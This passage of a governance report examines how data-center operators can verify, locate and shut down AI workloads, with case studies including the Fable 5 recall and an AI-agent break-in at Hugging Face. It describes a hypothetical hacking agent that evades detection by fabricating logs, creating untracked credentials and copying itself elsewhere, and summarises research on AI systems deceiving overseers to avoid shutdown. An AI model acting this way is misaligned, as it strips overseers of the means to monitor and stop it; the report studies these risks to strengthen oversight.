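Another proposal is to put a separate security device next to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out technical options for these devices, known as FlexHEGs. In one design, a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) suggests that data-center companies could use this kind of hardware to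 prove facts about the workloads they host. Operators would then answer a regulator's questions with evidence they currently can't get for themselves.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both FlexHEGs and the use of TEEs to verify AI workloads for regulators as needing more research and development, partly because confidential computing could not yet cover several GPUs at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly considers TEE-based governance practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier systems. Nvidia's newer products can protect several GPUs together, so size is now mainly an obstacle for large training runs. For inference, the greater obstacle is that these products don't report which model is running unless the tenant installs software that does.

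### Checking where a chip is

The key inside a chip can also help show where the chip is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the landmark. Using several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

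The true distance is usually much less than the limit, since signals travel more slowly in optical fiber than in a vacuum and rarely take a direct route. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted country if the measurements can't rule that out. This rule would be strict on owners with poor connections, and data centers that keep their machines off the internet would need a special arrangement to take part.

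*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the software version of this method as achievable in the near term. It cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method still depends on the chip's private key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could falsify the chip's location.

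Location checks are mainly for governments and chip makers that want to know whether exported chips have moved to a forbidden country, which is also the aim of some proposed chip laws. An operator already knows where its own machines are, and a location check would give it no information about the model running on them. The check could help a government find the operator responsible for a particular chip.

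### Who can trust the signature

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermine attestation on current server hardware. The hardware makers say their guarantees do not cover every attack of this kind. How much the attacks matter depends on who has physical access to the machine and who is relying on the attestation report.

A tenant is poorly placed to check whether the operator's machine is genuine, because the operator's employees can open the machine and the tenant may be on another continent. Attestation still makes spying much harder for someone with only remote access, such as a hacker who has broken into the operator's network. But a tenant worried about spying by the operator itself also has to rely on the operator's locks, cameras and staff.

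An operator that wants to know what its tenants are running is better placed, because tenants who rent virtual machines or bare metal normally never touch the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises more than one that somebody else owns. They add that a verifier can accept signatures only from a list of specific devices, instead of trusting every device the maker has certified. If an operator lists only its own chips, a tenant cannot mislead it with a key stolen from a chip in another company's data center.

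Software attacks remain possible, but the attestation report includes firmware versions, so the operator can reject versions with known flaws until the tenant or the operator installs an update. Colocation is less favorable to the operator because the tenant may own the machines and send its own technicians to work on them. The operator could supervise their visits, but it would still have to trust hardware that it did not choose and may not have inspected.

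The hardest case is a regulator that distrusts the operator. The company under investigation would control the building and the machines, and if it was also the developer, it would have a reason to hide a violation. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between companies that would avoid any risk of being caught, opponents that would spend heavily on secret tampering, and opponents that would not care who found out. Attestation may be adequate for the cautious companies, since a cloud provider has a lot to lose from a forged report.

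Against more determined opponents, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends working as nuclear inspectors do. They try to make sure that tampering leaves evidence, but don't expect to make it impossible. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras and random inspections to do this. A regulator would then need people to enter the data center and examine the machines, and the legal right to send them.

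## What can an operator switch off, and does the model stay off?

An operator's options for interrupting a workload range from canceling one customer's login to cutting the power to a whole campus. A broader interruption is more likely to reach the harmful model, but it also halts more unrelated work. These options work only on the operator's own premises, so a copy of the model elsewhere keeps running.

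### From one login to a whole site

The table lists interruptions from narrowest to broadest. The times are approximate and start when the operator gives the command, so they exclude the time spent finding the workload and deciding to stop it.

| Means | Who holds it | What it halts | Speed | Who else it affects | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Cloud provider or managed service | New logins and commands; in a managed service, use of the model | Minutes, or longer if temporary tokens stay valid | Everyone who shares the account | Running machines, stored data |
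| Cut quotas | Cloud provider or managed service | New machines, or requests above a limit | Minutes | The tenant's other projects | Machines already running |
| Stop an instance | Cloud provider | Every program on one rented machine | Seconds to minutes | Users of that copy of the model | Stored weights, saved training states, other copies |
| Isolate it from the network | Whoever supplies the connection | Contact with the outside | Seconds to minutes | All users of the machine | The running program and its memory |
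| Power down a machine | Cloud provider; in colocation, the tenant or the landlord | All work on the machine | Seconds | Any other tenants on it | Stored data |
| Power down a hall | Whoever runs the building | All work in the room | Minutes, if staff are ready | Every tenant in the hall | Stored data, copies in other halls |
| Power down a site | Whoever controls both the grid supply and the backup | All work at the site | Minutes to hours | Every tenant and their customers | Stored data, copies at other sites |

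Credentials are the passwords, keys and temporary tokens that let a person or program use an account. When the operator runs the model, every request needs a valid credential, so revoking a customer's credentials cuts off only that customer. Revocation is much less effective against a tenant that rents machines. The tenant can no longer create or change machines through the account, but machines already running can keep computing without logging in again.

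A quota caps the number of chips a tenant may use or the number of requests it may send per minute. Lowering the quota normally prevents new machines from starting but leaves existing ones in place. An operator that finds a service suspicious could lower its quota to keep it from growing while the operator calls the tenant. This would do little damage if the suspicion were wrong.

An instance is one rented machine, usually virtual. Stopping it ends every program inside and clears the memory, but the attached disks normally remain. Tenants with many users also tend to run software that automatically replaces failed machines. If an operator stops instances one at a time, this software may start new ones unless the operator first lowers the quota or revokes the tenant's credentials.

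A large training run is easy to interrupt, because its chips wait for each other's results and one missing machine can hold up thousands of others. It is also easy to resume. Because chips often fail, training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's working numbers. For a model with 70 billion weights, a checkpoint with three 4-byte numbers per weight takes up about 840 gigabytes. If a cluster of 10,000 GPUs saves one every hour, a stop loses at most 10,000 GPU-hours of work. Anyone who has the latest checkpoint and the training software can continue the run on another cluster that is large enough.

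An inference service loses even less when it is shut down. Its weights don't change while it runs, so restarting it means loading the same file again, and users lose only the answers in progress. An AI agent may also keep notes on its task, possibly in a database on a machine that the operator didn't shut down.

When an operator isolates a machine from the network, the model keeps running but can no longer receive prompts or send commands. That is enough to interrupt a break-in but may do little against a training run whose data is already in the building. A colocation landlord can cut only the connection it supplies, and the tenant may have bought another from a telecommunications company.

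An operator can switch off a single server through its management controller. A landlord without access to the controller may still be able to switch off the rack. Both methods work on confidential machines too, since the chip makers' guarantees don't cover availability.

A data hall is a large room whose racks share electrical and cooling equipment. An operator that has traced a model to a hall, but not to a machine, can stop it by cutting power to the whole hall. Everyone else with machines there loses service and may lose unsaved data. Shutting down the site does the same to every tenant in every hall. Even then, the service may continue, because cloud customers often pay for a second location in case of fire or flood, which also keeps their software running after a deliberate shutdown.

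### Matching the switch to the incident

Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, group these measures by "intervention level" in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). The levels range from the chips and buildings a model needs to the networks and software through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who need not be the developer or the owner of the technology.

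Operators at every level can act narrowly or broadly. A network company can block one address or disconnect many, and a data-center company can disconnect one chip or the whole building. An operator can be quite precise with only a power switch if it knows which chip to turn off. Otherwise, it has to use the broader measures.

The right measures also depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's network address, restricting access to the model, blocking the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnecting chips. If an agent has escaped a contained environment without its deployer noticing, several companies may have to combine broader measures.

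Before anyone orders a stop, Feldgoise and colleagues want to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An operator that doesn't know where on its machines the incident comes from can only guess at the least disruptive measure.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes the options as a ladder. Each option in the table is for use when those above it have failed.

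| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
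| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many companies, and their legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the US |

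Operators can switch models off at rungs 2, 4 and 5. At rung 4, the operator very likely has the equipment to do so but may not act. A court order could overcome a refusal, but would take time.

The report illustrates this with a hypothetical company that licenses a developer's private model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It creates so many credentials that nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

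In this situation, the data-center operator can shut down the customer's machines but has very little reason to. Its records show that the customer's billing is verified and the machines are busy. The operator would probably hear of the attack from a victim, and might have to decide whether to believe a stranger's complaint over its customer's honest denial.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier rungs might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The agent may have compromised the systems that people would use to monitor or stop it. Or the people responsible may not agree soon enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues don't treat these as independent accidents, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing people. That possibility also makes evidence from outside the agent's reach especially valuable. A victim's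 network logs and an operator's external power meter can contradict a tenant's logs, even when the tenant sincerely believes them.

### Cutting the power from outside

If the operator won't act, officials might try to have the electricity cut off. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do this quickly. They call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop" and say the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They list five ways an order could fail, including that officials may struggle to locate the agent's hardware, the site may have backup power, and it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply.

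Power grid rules were not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court order might eventually work, but an agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

The Brown report is about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. The finding also concerns what governments can force others to do. An operator that decides to switch off its own servers doesn't need a utility to disconnect the site, although the tenant may accuse it of breaking their contract.

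Even a fast and lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop the computers, because data centers have batteries that take over immediately and generators that can run as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

The US government has used this backup capacity to relieve the grid. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their generators so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order authorized an electricity distributor to move large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These measures are a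 poor precedent for stopping a model because they relied on backup power to replace the grid supply.

Some sites will have no grid supply for a utility to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas with its own gas power. Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 gigawatts some 30 miles away. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines also power the expansion of SpaceX's Colossus complex. If a site has both a grid connection and its own turbines, disconnecting it from the grid may only reduce its power supply.

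Officials would most need to cut the grid supply when an operator had refused to act, but that operator would probably also control the generators. The officials would then have to wait for the fuel to run out or send people with the legal authority to enter the site. A cooperative operator could turn off both the grid supply and the generators, but it could also turn off just the servers in question.

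### When a stop is worth the risk of a mistake

An operator that can't see inside a workload has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that it has flagged the right job, H the harm that a correct stop would avert, and C the cost of stopping the wrong job. The expected benefit of a stop is pH and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so a stop pays when:

pH > (1 − p)C

If one flag in four is right, as in the earlier example of searching for forbidden training runs, p is 0.25 and the condition becomes 0.25H > 0.75C, so H must be more than three times C. At p = 0.9, H only has to exceed one-ninth of C, while at p = 0.01 it has to exceed 99 times C.

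Suppose an attack is costing its victims $1 million an hour, and a correct stop would end it six hours early. H is then $6 million, and at p = 0.25 the operator should act if a wrongful stop would cost less than $2 million. A small software company might lose $50,000 from a lost day of testing. If a hospital group uses the job to help read emergency scans, the cost could easily exceed $2 million, and money would be a poor measure of the harm.

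Other customers on the same equipment complicate the calculation, because they lose service whether or not the operator has chosen the right job. Let B be their total loss, and let C now cover only the wrongly stopped tenant. The condition becomes:

pH > (1 − p)C + B

At p = 0.25, H must exceed 3C + 4B. If a wrongful stop would cost the suspected tenant $500,000 and affect nobody else, H must exceed $1.5 million. If the operator can stop that tenant only by shutting down a whole hall, and the other tenants there would lose $2 million, H must exceed $9.5 million. Finding the right machine would therefore let the operator avoid that $2 million loss, even if its suspicion of the tenant got no stronger.

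If many companies' products depend on one managed model, shutting it down also cuts off service to those companies' users. A utility, for example, might depend on the model to forecast demand. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruption at AI data centers can spread to connected critical infrastructure. It also says that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so customers who lose their machines may not find replacements soon.

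Military customers make a shutdown harder still. The US Defense Department called a gas-powered data center belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The operator of such a site could hardly treat a shutdown as an ordinary commercial decision. *Un-unpluggability*, a forum post about why AI systems may be hard to shut down, attributes the difficulty to a system's relationship with its surroundings. For example, a model could become harder to stop because a hospital had started using it, even if the model and its chips stayed the same.

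Customers can reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing for one. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organizations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work. A hospital that can return to its older software for a day loses less from a mistaken shutdown, so the operator can justify acting on weaker evidence.

The operator can also gather more evidence before acting, such as by comparing a victim's network logs with its own or asking the tenant for an explanation. If this raises p from 0.25 to 0.75, H needs to exceed only a third of C instead of three times C. But in the example above, a two-hour inquiry would cost the victims $2 million if the suspicion was correct. A temporary measure may therefore be better than waiting or closing the account. For example, the operator could isolate a few machines for ten minutes while it investigates, provided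 nobody's safety depends on them.

The rule counts all losses equally, whoever bears them. But an attack often harms people with no connection to the operator, while a wrongful stop loses the operator revenue and may get it sued. An operator that considered only its own losses would therefore stop too few workloads. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that incentives are "not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and operations.

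Automation could save time, but people would have to settle these questions in advance. OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI's system uses one AI to monitor the written reasoning of others, which gives the company much better evidence than an outside operator has from power and network readings alone. An operator that automated stops based on those readings would need a higher threshold for machines that serve a hospital than for machines running a student's experiment. It would also need to know which machines were which, but a tenant's account may not reveal who the tenant's customers are.

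### What keeps a model off

An operator can easily confirm that a machine is off, but this doesn't prove that the incident is over. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He thought local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026, but defenders still have to know where the system is running.

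A stop is most likely to last when one operator hosts every running copy of the model and controls every stored copy. The operator can then block access to both the machines and the storage, even if the stored files are encrypted. To keep the model off its machines, the operator must also find any other accounts the tenant has with it. Whether it can find them depends on how good its identity records are and whether resellers tell it who their customers are.

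An operator cannot control copies of a model held elsewhere. If a developer has kept its weights private and uses only a few operators, it can help by telling all of them to stop running the model. If it has licensed the weights to other companies, it may have no technical means of stopping their copies, as in the Brown report's example. Once a developer has published the weights, neither it nor any operator can withdraw every copy. Stopping one tenant may still be useful if that tenant is causing harm, but the model remains available to others.

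To keep a tenant off, operators have to agree or separately reach the same decision. A second operator may have no evidence against the tenant except the first operator's claim. It may also suspect that a competitor is trying to damage a customer, or it may want the tenant's business. A stop that depends on several companies therefore isn't complete until the slowest of them acts, which could cause delays unless they agreed beforehand on what evidence would be enough.

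In colocation, the tenant may own the hardware. The landlord can cut the power and lock the tenant out, but the machines and any weights stored on them still belong to the tenant. Unless a court or regulator orders otherwise, the landlord will probably have to let the tenant collect them eventually. The shutdown then lasts only until the tenant finds another building with enough power and cooling. That could take months for a large cluster, but a few servers are easier to place because they need very little space.

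National borders create a similar problem for governments. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to US authority and list computers outside US jurisdiction as one reason grid disconnection might fail. An operator with data centers in several countries can send a shutdown command to all of them, although local law may restrict its actions there. It has no power over a foreign company's machines, and a government that wanted those turned off would need help from the country where they are located.

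Stopping a training run is more likely to have a lasting effect than stopping a finished model, because training needs so much more hardware. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to serve a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, training on 15 trillion tokens at 420 billion operations per token would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That would occupy roughly 6,100 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization. The finished model's 140 gigabytes of weights just fit on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

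A tenant that loses a training cluster may have nowhere to continue training, even if it saved every checkpoint, especially while AI computing is scarce. Restarting an inference service on a small scale takes far fewer chips. A popular chatbot needs many GPUs to serve its users, and the largest models need many to run even one copy. But a model that is breaking into a company's network may have only one user, so a shutdown that ends a large commercial service could leave a small harmful one able to resume.

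A stop also has to come in time. Colgan and colleagues say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. For an agent that might do this, the condition for a useful stop is roughly:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to restart elsewhere

An operator can usually act within minutes, so a faster switch would save very little time. Most of the delay would come from detecting the problem and deciding what to do, especially if the decision has to go through a court.

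The earlier calculation should also include the chance that a stop fails, because H includes only the harm that the stop prevents. If a correct stop has an even chance of working and prevents nothing when it fails, then at p = 0.25 the harm at stake must exceed six times C rather than three. If the model always comes back after three hours, H is the harm it would have done in those hours plus any later harm the victims use the time to prevent. They could change their passwords and repair the flaw that let the agent in, which would make a second attack harder.

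Some proposals would build a stop into the chips so that it could apply to more than one operator. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible data-center controls. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. This would be far quicker than waiting for a month-long license to expire. If the authorities could withhold the message from particular chips, they could stop a model even when its operator refused to cooperate. But they would still have to know which chips were running it, and a fault in the messaging system could shut down every hospital and utility that depended on such chips. Chips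 without the feature, including older ones, would keep working.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. Shutdowns by operators can help with the first kind if someone can still find enough of the running copies to make a difference. For the second, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. Hospitals and utilities would have to make those investments before an incident, and the investments would also help against ordinary criminals.

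## What happened when operators and developers cut off access?

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a public record to test the analysis so far. Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's cloud service. Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over whether Anthropic could switch off a model on military systems. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, removed OpenAI's agents from its servers after a break-in. The warnings came from a newspaper, another company's researchers, a contract dispute and the victim of the break-in, and nobody reported learning of the problem from a power meter or a workload classifier.

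### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Israel's military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and hired an outside law firm to conduct it. On September 25, 50 days after the article appeared, it disabled some of the services that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was using.

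In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had never accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

This is Microsoft's account of its own conduct, but it is plausible, because an operator needs consumption figures to bill its customers. Those figures could show that a government customer was paying for a lot of storage, but not that the stored files were phone calls. Microsoft relied on the newspaper for that, whose sources, Smith wrote, "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft then used its own records to check the parts of the accusation it could.

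Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, through which customers buy and manage Azure services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a spokesperson for the protest group No Azure for Apartheid said that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was still intact.

The unit had probably moved the data by then. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had kept as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in a Dutch data center. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that the unit appeared to have moved the calls out of the country within days of the earlier article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to AWS.

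Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a steady 106 gigabits per second. Traffic on that scale should have been obvious in Microsoft's network records. Microsoft could perhaps have blocked large transfers while it investigated, but that would have meant freezing a government's data with only a newspaper article as evidence.

The case mainly concerned stored data, and a tenant trying to protect a model could leave much faster. At the same speed, copying the 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier 70-billion-weight example to another site would take about 11 seconds. An operator that spends weeks on a review should assume the tenant has already copied its weights elsewhere.

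### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. A small group of cybersecurity partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Both were offline by Friday night.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials about it on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, was selling Fable through Bedrock, its managed model service. Amazon's evidence came from prompts its own researchers had written, so nobody needed to read the customer prompts that Anthropic was retaining.

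An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

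The government gave the order, but Anthropic carried it out, and the companies reselling the model acted after Anthropic did. At 9:26 p.m. AWS posted a notice saying that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub suspended Fable in its Copilot programming assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). Both companies left Anthropic's other models running.

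Even within AWS, more than one company could cut off access to Fable. AWS (2026) had launched the model both on Bedrock and on a separate platform that Anthropic operates but AWS bills for. An AWS customer might not have noticed the difference, but an official trying to stop the model would have needed to know which company to contact about each platform.

The cut-off came less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the first demand. Anthropic's executives were also talking with officials after they learned the export rules were coming, so the technical work may have taken only a small part of that time.

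Whether the recall prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, anyone who wanted this help could have switched to another model that evening. The recall would then have prevented almost no harm, yet it cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

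Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the administration was also worried about Mythos because it surpassed other models. The vulnerabilities in the report can't show whether that worry is justified, because it concerns what the model might do if others used it.

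Access came back in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Those customers may have regained access first because a short list of organizations is much easier to check than the nationality of every user. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS on July 1.

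Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to screen requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests than before. The recall lasted as long as the government wanted because Anthropic had never published the weights and the companies serving the model cooperated.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, the US government had accused Anthropic of having too much control over its models. Its usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would designate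 the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" its model after deployment. A department memorandum had argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic hands the model over to the department or a main contractor, and it cannot see the prompts after deployment. The model does not change on its own. Updating it requires replacing it with a newly trained model, which the department and the cloud providers test before use.

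Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on the two uses was therefore only contractual. If the military had broken it, Anthropic would have had no technical way to notice or to stop the model.

These facts come largely from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, and the company had an interest in playing down its control. The government had an equally strong interest in proving him wrong but did not try to. On March 17 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum, told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The department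 later said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The remaining fear was that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. The District Court observed that many defense suppliers could try something similar with their own software. A sabotaged update would also be a slow and unreliable way to stop a model, because the customer has to test it and choose to install it, and can keep running the old version in the meantime.

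The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but the company lost a parallel case. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude, finding "ample support" for the view that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Two courts were involved because the department had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon do without Claude but does not give Anthropic a way to turn it off.

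The agencies using Claude had no such difficulty. According to the District Court, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the president's order, the Department of Homeland Security's leadership called for firewall blocks, and Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems within about a week. None of them needed Anthropic's help. A preliminary injunction suspended these measures on March 26.

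The Pentagon gave itself much longer. Its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said Anthropic would have to keep providing its services for up to six months. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so switching it off at once would have broken those products. Before the lawsuit, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply the model without its restrictions. A customer that depends this heavily on a model will resist anyone else being able to shut it off, for whatever reason.

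### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had caught an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the attacker "an autonomous AI agent system". The agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

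Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its security software uses a language model to separate significant signals from routine activity, and it detected the intruder from a combination of such signals, SecurityBrief UK reported. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened and which credentials the attacker had touched.

All of this evidence came from the victim's own servers, so a company hosting OpenAI's agents would not have had it. The host might have seen traffic going to Hugging Face, but the destination alone would not have looked suspicious, because AI developers routinely download models and datasets from there.

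Hugging Face also ended the intrusion. It closed the agents' entry route, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which were running on someone else's computers and could in principle have moved on to another target. Only OpenAI, or whoever operated the machines, could shut the agents down. When Axios covered the incident on July 20 in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the attacker was still unnamed. Victims who can't identify their attacker can defend themselves, but they don't know which operator to ask for a shutdown.

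### Comparing the four cases

These four publicized cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because reporters tend to cover cut-offs that cause a dispute or come too late. They rarely cover an operator that quietly suspends a fraudulent account, or one that hosts a harmful model for months without noticing. The cases also differ in what was at stake, from stored phone calls to a commercial model with a vast number of users.

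| | Microsoft | Fable 5 | Pentagon | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Newspaper article | Amazon's tests of the model | Contract dispute | The victim's security software |
| Did anyone read customer content? | Microsoft says it did not | No need; the researchers wrote their own prompts | Anthropic could not | No need; the victim had its own logs |
| Means | Disabled subscriptions | Anthropic and resellers withdrew the models | Agencies blocked Claude; Anthropic had no switch | Removed the intruder and revoked credentials |
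| Time | 50 days from the article | Under 5 hours from the order | Same day at some agencies; up to 180 days at the Pentagon | Probably a few days |
| What continued | Most of the contract; the data apparently moved | Anthropic's other models | Claude on military systems during the phase-out | Hugging Face's public service; its defenses could not halt the agents |
| Hardest task | Keeping it stopped | Deciding | Interrupting, for the developer | Finding the workload |

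Microsoft found the problem only after a leak to a newspaper, so finding it was arguably harder. But finding it sooner would not have changed the outcome much, because the unit could rent storage from another company, and Microsoft had no say over what that company accepted.

In the Fable case, every company involved knew where the model was and could remove it within an evening. It was harder to judge whether one report justified removing it, and the people who had read the report disagreed.

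In the Pentagon case, Anthropic could not interrupt Claude, but an agency with a firewall could do so easily. The hard part for the Pentagon was finding a replacement, which isn't one of the four tasks but can delay all of them.

The break-in at Hugging Face was discovered fairly quickly, but another company controlled the workload behind it. Before the agents could be shut down, someone had to connect the events in Hugging Face's logs with OpenAI's evaluation.

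## Do laws and proposals ask operators for things they can do?

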